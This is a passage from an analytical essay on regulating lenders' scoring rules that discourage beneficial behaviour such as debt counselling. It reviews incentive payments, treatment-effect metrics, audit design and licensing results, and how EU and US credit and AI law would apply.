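At a rate of 0.29, the lender changes its rule only to avoid the charge. There is no improvement to pay for, so neither the regulator nor the lender pays anything. If the regulator paid for improvement but never charged for decline, the lender could keep its harmful rule and forgo the bonus. The rate would then have to reach 0.58 before the lender changed its rule, and the lender would go from lowering repayment by 0.49 to raising it by 0.49.

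At 0.875 the lender ignores counselling, as it would if the regulator banned negative weights. The ban costs the public nothing, while the payment costs 0.79 per borrower and leaves the lender better off than without regulation. The regulator can avoid most of this expense by paying only for improvement above a fixed target and charging for any shortfall, which doesn't change which rule is best for the lender.

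The larger difficulty is setting the rate, because the break-even payment, unlike the cosine requirement, depends on α and γ. If applicants responded half as strongly, the necessary rate would rise from 0.29 to 1.58. A regulator could start low and raise the rate until measured improvement turned positive, but applicants would become worse at repaying in the meantime. I would use a limit to prevent harm and use payments only to encourage improvement beyond it, where a mistake in the rate costs money but doesn't leave people worse at repaying.

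### Why a test of results can backfire

Borrowers' repayment is much easier to measure than their improvement. But if the regulator paid the lender s for each unit of borrowers' average repayment, the lender's objective would be multiplied by 1 + s, so its best rule would stay the same however large the payment.

Requiring a minimum average repayment among borrowers could do harm. When the lender ignores counselling, its borrowers' average repayment is 1.40. If it switches to the rule that penalises counselling, the average rises to 1.98 because the lender now picks people who were already better at repaying, but each applicant's own prospective repayment falls by 1.39. A regulator that looked only at borrowers would mistake this change for an improvement.

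In the 1990s, New York's health department published death rates from surgery so that the public could compare hospitals. A hospital can lower its death rate by operating well, but also by turning away patients who are likely to die. Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that publication led hospitals to select healthier patients and left severely ill patients with much worse outcomes. In *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics*, Wang, Bates and colleagues (2023) build on this finding to propose how regulators should score hospitals. They also cite later studies questioning how well published quality measures reflect patients' outcomes.

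The surgeons in the New York case choose patients one at a time and can see much that a statistician cannot. The case shows that selection can make a measure of quality unreliable, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be among lenders or colleges.

### Scoring the total effect

Wang and colleagues compare three ways to score a hospital. In an invented example that shows the difference, a hospital has 100 patients of each of three kinds and can operate on any number of them.

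| Condition | Survive without surgery | Survive with surgery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | 99 | 97 |
| Moderate | 85 | 95 |
| Severe | 40 | 70 |

If the regulator scores the hospital on the survival rate of the patients it operates on, the hospital does best by operating only on mild cases. It reports 97% survival, but two patients die who would have lived without surgery. If the score is the average gain from surgery, the hospital operates only on severe cases, because adding moderate ones would lower the average. This saves 30 lives. If the score is the total gain, the hospital operates on both moderate and severe cases and saves 40.

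The last of these, the "total treatment effect", adds up, over all treated patients, the difference between each patient's outcome and what it would have been without treatment. Wang and colleagues prove that a hospital maximising this score makes the best choices for patients, provided the regulator's estimates of untreated outcomes are right on average and the hospital has no private information. If the hospital maximises its survival rate instead, there is no limit to how much worse than ideal its choices can be.

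An unadjusted total favours large hospitals, so it is a poor way to rank them. Wang and colleagues fix this by weighting patients so that each hospital's mix matches a common reference population. The weights don't change which patients a hospital wants to treat, because every patient who benefits still raises its score and every patient harmed still lowers it.

Private information is harder to deal with. Suppose two patients look the same to the regulator, but the surgeon knows that one is sturdier. Operating on the sturdier patient earns the hospital credit for a recovery that would have happened without surgery. Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss per patient is at most twice the average amount by which the hospital's private knowledge changes the forecast of how patients would do without treatment.

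Their simulation with data on 7,264 stroke patients shows how this can go wrong. They fitted a model to the data and treated its predictions as the truth. With full information, scoring the total effect produced a small average benefit of 0.025 on a scale from −4 to 3. When the regulator knew nothing about individual patients, it produced an average harm of 0.049. When the regulator adjusted for age and sex alone, the harm grew to 0.064, so adjusting for a few visible characteristics can be worse than not adjusting at all.

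For a lender, the equivalent of an untreated outcome is how someone would have repaid if the rule had given them no reason to change. If a regulator predicted this from applicants' records, it would reward the lender for finding people whose hidden background was better than their records suggested. Comparing people randomly assigned to different rules would work better. The regulator should also count everyone who responds to the rule, including people the lender turns down.

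### Regulating a firm that knows more

The lender usually knows more than the regulator about its applicants, its data and its own motives. Economists have studied this problem mainly in work on discrimination. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) models a regulator who oversees many firms, some of which give less weight to the outcomes of a disadvantaged group. The regulator can't tell which firms these are and can only ban firms from using certain characteristics.

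When people make the decisions, allowing or banning particular inputs is a blunt tool. A firm may use postcodes because they predict repayment, or because they help it screen out the disadvantaged group. Allowing postcodes helps both kinds of firm, while banning them makes honest firms' predictions worse. Some discrimination always remains, whichever rule the regulator chooses.

Algorithms change this if firms disclose their training data, training procedure and decision rule, because the regulator can then work out which characteristics predict the outcome. Rambachan and colleagues show that it should let the decision rule use all of these characteristics except group membership, and no others. A discriminating firm then has no way to single out the group, so it ranks people just as an honest firm would, and discrimination disappears. If firms disclose only the decision rule, algorithms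 don't help, because the regulator still can't tell why a firm uses a characteristic.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The regulator wants only what a non-discriminating firm would do, everyone agrees on which outcome matters, and there is enough data to remove sampling error. People with the same predictive characteristics have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to. Most importantly here, applicants' characteristics are fixed, so nobody responds to the rule.

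That last assumption matters a great deal for the lender that penalises counselling. Counselling is correlated with a worse hidden background, so a regulator following this approach would let the lender count it against people. Full disclosure would show that the lender was honest about its predictions, but not that its rule discourages people from getting counselling that helps them.

### Restrictions in advance or audits afterwards

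Full disclosure may not be possible if a model has thousands of parameters or the firm protects it as a trade secret. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) assume that the regulator can see only a simple summary of the model, such as how it depends on a handful of variables. The regulator first announces any restrictions and the kind of audit it will do. The lender then trains and uses its model. Finally, the regulator audits the summary, and failing the audit is ruinous for the lender.

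A regulator could allow only models simple enough for it to understand completely. This would prevent the lender from hiding anything, but also from adapting its predictions to new information. Blattner and colleagues find that the regulator should instead allow complex models and audit them, as long as the difference between the lender's aims and the regulator's is small relative to the uncertainty about future conditions.

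The audit works best if it targets what the lender and regulator disagree about. In Blattner and colleagues' 2024 revision, a lender trains a credit model on data from more than 200,000 borrowers, using over 500 features. The table shows how much more likely the model is to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants.

| Regulation | Difference in approval rates (percentage points) |
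| --- | --- |
| None | 4.5 |
| Simple models only | 3.5 |
| Audit of the model's average behaviour | 0.9 |
| Audit aimed at differences between groups | Close to zero |

The simple model was also considerably worse at predicting default. The lenders are simulated using real credit records, so the figures show what the different audits can detect, not how actual lenders would behave.

Blattner and colleagues don't let applicants respond either. In their model, who applies and how they repay depend on outside conditions, such as a recession, not on the lender's rule. This limits what a regulator concerned with responses can learn from their comparison. The invented lender's rule has only two weights and is completely transparent, yet it lowers repayment.

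The idea of a targeted audit also applies here. For a linear rule, the cosine requirement already works as one. For a complex model, an auditor could take a sample of applicants, move each person's features a small step in the direction v, and check whether the score rises. Under the same assumptions about effort, people's responses improve their outcomes where the score rises and worsen them where it falls. This test extends the model in Vo and colleagues, and the auditor needs only query access to the lender's model and an estimate of v.

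### When to check

*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) distinguishes rules about how a firm may train its model, rules about the finished model, and rules about results. The paper points out that an algorithm, unlike a human loan officer, is complete before it makes any decisions, so a regulator can inspect it before it does harm.

In the paper's example, a lender chooses between a risky and a conservative rule after seeing its training data. The lender prefers the risky rule whether the data suggest good times ahead or a certain downturn, while the regulator prefers it only when they suggest good times. An audit costs c.

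| Approach | Regulator's average result | Lender's average profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No regulation | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Heavy penalty after any bad result | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Audit of every model before use | 2.75 − c | 3.75 |
| Audit only after a bad result | 2.75 − c/4 | 3.75 |

The heavy penalty makes the lender too cautious, because even a sensible choice can turn out badly if the economy does badly. An audit can separate bad luck from a bad decision. If the regulator waits for a bad result before auditing, it carries out only a quarter as many audits, and the threat of an audit is still enough to make the lender comply.

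Auditing only when defaults rise would not work for the lender that penalises counselling, because its borrowers repay *better* when it adopts the harmful rule. Gillis and colleagues also note that penalties based on results alone may be enough when the data a firm trains on closely resemble the data it later encounters. That resemblance can't be assumed when people respond, because the rule itself changes the applicants. Both points favour checking the weights before the lender uses them. Later audits are still necessary because v can change when new tools appear, but a comparison group's repayment should trigger them, not the lender's own default rate.

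### What a regulator can enforce from outside

Sometimes the regulator sees neither a firm's decision rule nor its training data, and has to judge the firm by its results on a sample of cases. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when such a regulator can deter every firm that violates a requirement without driving out any firm that complies.

In their model, a firm pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence, which determines how much it can earn from the evidence its system produces. The regulator wants to offer licences that every compliant firm can profit from but that keep violators out because they expect to earn no more than the fee. For example, if the fee is 100 and the licence pays 100 plus 50 for each unit of average improvement, a lender that ignores counselling would expect to earn 145 and enter. The lender that penalises counselling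 would stay out because it would expect only about 75.

Singh and colleagues prove that suitable licences exist exactly when the set of violating evidence is closed and convex. "Evidence" means the full pattern of results that a system would produce over many cases. The set is convex if any random mixture of two violating patterns also violates the requirement, and closed if it includes its own boundary, so that a firm exactly at the limit counts as a violator.

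The set of violating systems must be convex because a licence's expected payment is an average. Suppose two systems violate the requirement, and neither can expect to recover the fee under any licence. A firm that uses each system for half its cases has an expected payment halfway between theirs, so it can't expect to recover the fee either. If the requirement counts this mixture as compliant, the regulator can't enforce it, because any set of licences that admits the mixture also admits at least one of the violating systems.

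One simulation has three prohibited patterns, each with the same three possible results. In each pattern, two results occur 35% of the time and the third, which differs from pattern to pattern, occurs 30% of the time. A firm that uses all three patterns equally often produces each result a third of the time, which matches none of the prohibited patterns. The firm got a profitable licence from a regulator that tested it against each pattern separately, but not from one that also tested it against all mixtures of the patterns.

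### Applying the test to outcomes and selection chances

Singh and colleagues don't discuss applicants who respond to rules, but we can apply their theorem to the requirement that average outcomes must not fall. If two rules each lower average outcomes, using one for some applicants and the other for the rest lowers them too, so the set of rules that violate the requirement is convex. To make that set closed, the regulator has to require that average outcomes rise by more than some minimum. The cosine requirement also needed a minimum, but for a different reason. The outcome requirement can therefore pass the test, but only if the regulator can measure changes in outcomes separately from selection.

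A second condition is that the lender must not sharply cut people's chances of selection. Suppose the lender currently penalises counselling and accepts the top half of its applicants. The regulator requires that average outcomes be better than if nobody had responded, and that fewer than 30% of those the lender now accepts lose their place. The only ready-made rules the lender can buy are its present one and the rule along v. Baselines vary as in the bound on selection chances.

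| Option | Average change in repayment | Accepted applicants who lose their place | Meets both conditions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the present rule | −0.49 | 0% | No |
| Use the rule along v | 1.84 | 59% | No |
| Present rule for 60% of applicants, the other for 40% | 0.44 | 23% | Yes |

The lender passes by mixing two rules that would each fail alone. For this to work, it has to tell applicants which rule applies to them, so that they respond to that rule and not to a blend. Most applicants still face the rule that makes them worse at repaying, yet the averages look acceptable. The violating set is therefore not convex, so no system of licences based only on outside evidence can enforce both conditions perfectly. The same is generally true of checklists. A firm violates a checklist by failing any one item, but mixing systems that fail different items can bring the average for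 every item within its limit.

Singh and colleagues suggest two ways round this. The regulator can treat every mixture of violators as a violator, which keeps out all violators but also some firms that comply. Or it can replace the checklist with a single weighted average, such as the average improvement minus a penalty for each person who loses their place. A weighted average is enforceable, but a large enough improvement for some people could offset any number of lost places.

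A regulator that can see the published weights can do better by applying both conditions to each rule separately. Neither rule in the example would pass, so the lender would have to find one that did. A rule that ignores counselling would pass, since it raises repayment by 0.90 and 25% of accepted applicants lose their place. The regulator would need an exception for approved trials, which assign people to different rules.

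The licences also have to control what a firm earns. The hypothetical lender profits from picking good borrowers whether or not it has a good licence, so a licence that rewards improvement must pay enough to outweigh that profit.

### How people and firms respond to announced audits

Applicants and firms can also respond to audits. Applicants, for example, might falsely report that they attended counselling. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies how often to check such claims when people know the audit rates in advance.

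Suppose a loan on good terms is worth 2 to an applicant and an ordinary loan is worth 1. Someone who falsely claims the good terms pays a penalty of 4 if an audit catches them. If the audit rate is p, lying is worth 2 − 4p on average and honesty is worth 1, so applicants do better by being honest once the rate is above 25%. At exactly 25% they are indifferent, and Das and colleagues cautiously assume that people then do whatever is worst for the auditor. The best policy may therefore be one the auditor can approach but not reach.

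Das and colleagues find that, under their assumptions, an auditor who waits to see what people claim and then adjusts the audit rates does no better than one who fixes the rates in advance. One assumption is that no single person's claim noticeably changes the overall pattern of claims. That is reasonable for benefit claimants or borrowers, but not for a market with a few large lenders, so the result gives little guidance on how to audit firms.

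Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, study how a firm responds to being audited. The auditor receives statistics on several kinds of harm, with random noise added to protect the people in the data. The auditor divides limited accuracy and follow-up work among the statistics and announces the division. The firm then decides which harms to reduce based on its own costs and what the audit is likely to expose, so it puts more effort into reducing the harms that the auditor watches closely.

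In the worked example, three harms each start at 1, and the auditor considers the first harm three times as important as each of the other two.

| Auditor's attention | Remaining harms | Total, weighted by importance | Unweighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 0.84, 0.84, 0.84 | 4.19 | 2.51 |
| Mostly on the first harm | 0.69, 0.95, 0.95 | 3.97 | 2.59 |

Concentrating on the important harm lowers the weighted total by about 5%, but the other two harms grow, so whether this is an improvement depends on the weights. Burnat and Davidson also offer a way to choose the division that anticipates the firm's response. In simulations, it reduced their measure of poorly observed harm by 5–14% when all harms mattered equally and by 20–44% when they didn't. The evidence is synthetic, and they assume that the firm knows exactly where the auditor will look.

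The same thing could happen with lenders. If an audit measures repayment in the largest group of applicants, a lender has reason to adjust its rule for that group and neglect a smaller one, such as shift workers who find counselling hard to attend. Privacy protection makes this worse, because the same amount of noise obscures more about a small group. Checking published weights doesn't create this incentive. Once the regulator has an improvement direction for each group, it can test a rule against all of them with almost no extra work, so the lender gains nothing by guessing which group the regulator will examine.

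## What existing law asks of these rules

The regulators in these models can ban a rule because it makes people worse at repaying, but a real regulator needs a law that gives it this power. Suppose the invented lender turns down a borrower and tells her that she has had "too many counselling sessions". The stated reason is accurate, and she could raise her score by giving up counselling, even though counselling helps her repay.

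How far a law could deal with this depends on the answers to four questions. Does it limit the weights a lender may use? Does it require anyone to measure how people respond to the rule, and what happens to them as a result? Does it protect people's chances of selection, and compared with what baseline? Does it give the regulator data that could reveal what causes repayment?

### Which laws apply in December 2026

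The European Union's AI Act classes systems as "high-risk" if they assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or decide who gets into a school or college. Most duties for these systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

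A system already on the market when the duties begin stays exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether new weights alone count as a significant change. If they do, a lender with a harmful old rule has a reason to keep it. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it might not cover a lender that set its two weights by hand.

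Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21, December 2023), a lender had refused a loan after getting a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. A credit agency therefore can't avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to the lender. From 20 November 2026, national laws under a new consumer credit directive are also due to give applicants a right to an explanation and human review when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically.

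In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, prohibit discrimination in lending and require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, proposed that the regulation no longer cover lending rules that apply equally to everyone but disadvantage a protected group in practice. The proposal did not change the duty to give reasons.

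Colorado's first law on automated decisions, passed in 2024, never took effect. After a federal lawsuit challenged it, the attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce it while its replacement was pending, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The governor signed a narrower act on 14 May 2026. The act's duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 he must first give a company 60 days to correct any violation that can be corrected.

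The detailed rules were still in draft at a public hearing on 26 October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that businesses had no binding grace period, only a promise that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

The table gives short answers to the four questions.

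| Law | Limits the weights? | Must anyone measure people's responses? | Protection for selection chances | Data for learning about causes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act | No, though it bans some practices | Not expressly | Fundamental rights, including equal treatment | Documentation and training data |
| GDPR and EU consumer credit law | No, though some data are off limits | No | A right to contest a decision | Explanations of single decisions |
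| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Only for age, though some characteristics are off limits | No | Equal treatment of protected groups | Application records, usually for 25 months |
| Colorado's 2026 act | No | No | Human review after a refusal | Compliance records, for three years |

### Limits on the weights

Regulation B contains the clearest limit on a weight. A lender may score applicants' ages if its system is statistically sound, but it may not give anyone aged 62 or over a negative value for their age. A regulator could ban a negative weight on counselling in the same way. The age rule doesn't change anyone's behaviour, because people can't change their age, but it is a precedent for writing such a limit into law.

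These laws mostly restrict which facts a lender may use. Regulation B bars lenders from using race, sex and religion, among other characteristics. The consumer credit directive bars them from using data from social networks and sensitive data such as health records. Neither list includes the number of debt-counselling sessions, and nothing in the AI Act or Colorado's act specifies how much weight a lender should give that number.

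Colorado has moved away from controlling the rules themselves. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new act drops the risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care that the 2024 law would have imposed. According to ZwillGen, another law firm, it also drops the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, though companies remain liable under older discrimination laws. The act now mainly requires companies to tell people about decisions and let them challenge the result.

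### Effects on people's behaviour

None of these laws expressly requires a lender to find out whether its rule makes people better or worse at repaying. The AI Act leaves the most room for such a requirement. From December 2027, the developer of a high-risk system must identify the system's foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A lender that uses such a system to assess creditworthiness must also list the specific risks of harm to the people it affects. Most private employers do not have to make this list.

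A supervisor could reasonably ask a lender to include people's responses in that list. Once the lender publishes a negative weight on counselling, it can foresee that someone may give up counselling, default and lose their home. But the lender could reply that the Act mentions no such test. A supervisor that wants the information should therefore ask for it in guidance before the duties begin.

The Act does address one kind of feedback. It requires developers to look for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as when a lender's decisions determine whose repayment records it can learn from. The concern is that the system will treat people unfairly in future. In the invented example, everyone's repayment falls equally, so developers looking for unequal treatment would find none.

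Developers must also monitor how a system performs after release. If they monitored only the lender's own borrowers, the harmful rule would look like a success. The European Union's amending regulation requires the European Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. The Commission could use that guidance to recommend comparing applicants who face different rules.

Regulation B requires a lender that uses age in its credit scores to check its system periodically against actual repayment. The lender would find that people with a given score repay less than people with that score used to, because the rule that penalises counselling raises scores while lowering expected repayment. But everyone has cut back on counselling equally, so those who attend the most are still the riskiest borrowers. The lender can therefore correct its predictions by raising the pass mark,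 and has no reason to change the weight on counselling.

### Selection chances and their benchmark

Vo and colleagues judge a person's chance of selection against the causal weights, but none of these laws does so. Discrimination law compares people with members of other groups. Under Regulation B, a scoring system is sound if it separates good borrowers from bad ones at a statistically significant rate.

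A weight can meet these standards even if it has the wrong causal sign, such as the predictive weight of −0.2 for counselling in the earlier example. The lender could defend it with good data and an honest analysis.

Other protections apply to single decisions. The GDPR lets people contest many automated decisions and ask for a human to step in. Colorado's act gives people a right to human review after a refusal, and the 6 May version of the bill, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), requires the reviewer to consider the primary evidence rather than default to the system's output. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), California's rules, which also begin on 1 January 2027, go further by requiring businesses to let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions systems.

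A sensible reviewer might lend to the rejected borrower because counselling has made her a better risk. That would help her, but the negative weight on counselling would still discourage the next applicant from seeking it.

Colorado's detailed notice and right to review also depend on an "adverse outcome", such as a refusal or much worse terms. An applicant who gives up counselling and then gets a loan has had no adverse outcome, so the act offers them neither notice nor review, even though the rule has made them more likely to default on the loan.

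### Data from which a regulator could learn

The AI Act will give authorities extensive access to the documentation and training data of high-risk systems. Since the 2026 amendments, bodies that protect fundamental rights can get documents through those authorities if they need them for their work. This access would be enough to discover that a lender penalises counselling, but not to show that counselling helps, because training data usually record repayment only for accepted applicants.

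In the United States, Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep applications for consumer credit for 25 months after telling applicants the decision, which is too short to follow most mortgages. Colorado requires three years of records, and the 6 May version of the bill mentions version numbers and change logs, which would show when a lender changed its rule. A regulator could then treat past changes as experiments, provided they were unrelated to who was applying. It would also need the weights in each version and data on later repayment, but a lender may be able to prove that it sent the right notices without keeping these.

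The EU's AI Act also lets companies test high-risk systems on real people before release, under a plan that an authority approves. Participants must normally consent, and a test can last six months, renewable once for another six. A lender could use such a test to publish scaled versions of a rule and estimate the improvement direction v. In a year, the lender would see missed payments but few of the eventual defaults, and volunteers may respond differently from other applicants.

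Testing whether a rule harms one group may require sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health. The amending regulation allows companies to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. This permission might cover estimating v for each group to find unequal harm, but it doesn't obviously cover studying whether a rule harms everyone.

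### "Too many counselling sessions"

The rejected borrower's notice is more informative than American law requires. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender needn't explain how a factor counted against an applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", so "number of counselling sessions" would presumably be enough. A borrower who took this to mean "too few" might attend more, which would lower her score but make her better at repaying.

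The commentary also allows the lender to give as its reasons the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for all applicants. As with the insurer's driving course, these factors set her apart from others but may not be the best ones for her to change.

Colorado's requirements would add little for her. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft of 11 August that the department revised in October, accepts "credit score and length of employment" as a specific enough reason. If a score was a principal reason, the company would have to disclose it. Notices must also be accurate and not misleading, but "too many counselling sessions" would meet the accuracy requirement. Under the 6 May version of the bill, a lender's federal notice can also serve as its Colorado notice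 if it meets Colorado's requirements.

Giving a borrower an accurate reason can reduce her expected repayment more than publishing the whole rule would. If the borrower knows that the weights are (−0.71, 0.71), she gives up counselling but also makes more payments on time, and her expected repayment falls by 0.49. If she hears only about counselling and guesses its weight correctly, she gives up just as much counselling but does nothing about her payments, and her expected repayment falls by 1.13.

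European law would give her a fuller explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of how personal data led to the result, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. It suggested that the credit agency could explain how much different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims that this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

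For the borrower, such an explanation might be "we would have approved you if you had attended three fewer counselling sessions". She would no longer have to guess how counselling affected the decision, and her incentive to avoid it would be even clearer.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, notes that this right applies even when a human takes part in the decision, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR. The 2026 amendments did not postpone Article 86, so it formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the provision that makes a credit-scoring system "high-risk" does not apply until December 2027, so the borrower probably can't use the right before then. Even when she can, Article 86 does not require the lender to say whether a change that raises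 her score would help her repay.

Two existing prohibitions come close to treating the incentive as a harm. One is in the AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including their economic situation, and so distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if the developer or lender did not intend the distortion. It could protect people in debt, who could suffer serious losses if a system leads them to give up useful counselling. An authority would still have to show that the system exploits their situation. A lender has a strong defence if it counts counselling against applicants because counselling predicts default, and does so for every applicant.

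The other prohibition, in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars lenders from discriminating against someone for using, in good faith, a right under federal consumer credit law. For example, a lender can't penalise people for disputing errors in their credit reports, which would discourage them from getting the errors corrected. Ordinary debt counselling does not seem to be such a right, but lawmakers could extend the protection to it. That would be a simple way to forbid the negative weight, and a regulator could enforce it without an estimate of v.

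There is a good case for such an extension in Europe. The consumer credit directive requires lenders to refer borrowers with payment difficulties to debt-advice services, but it does not expressly stop a lender from later counting the use of those services against them.

The borrower may have indirect remedies in the meantime. If people from a protected group seek counselling more often, the negative weight on counselling might amount to indirect discrimination in Europe. The same argument is less secure under US federal credit law because a 2025 proposal would end this type of claim. In either place, the lender could answer that counselling predicts default, and the argument fails if all groups use counselling equally.

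Duties of accuracy help the applicant if the lender has recorded sessions that never took place. The GDPR and Colorado's act both let her correct the record, though Zweifel-Keegan notes that Colorado's right does not cover predictions and scores. If the record is right, these duties give the lender a reason to keep the weight it places on the sessions.

Consumer protection law is more promising, because it can cover a harm that falls on everyone equally. Under the US federal test, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A regulator could argue that the lender pushes people to give up help they need and that the resulting defaults are the injury. The lender would reply that people can keep getting that help and apply elsewhere. That reply is weaker if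 the lender's competitors use the same rule.

To win, the regulator would have to prove that counselling helps people repay and that the rule makes them give it up. None of these laws requires the lender to produce that causal evidence.
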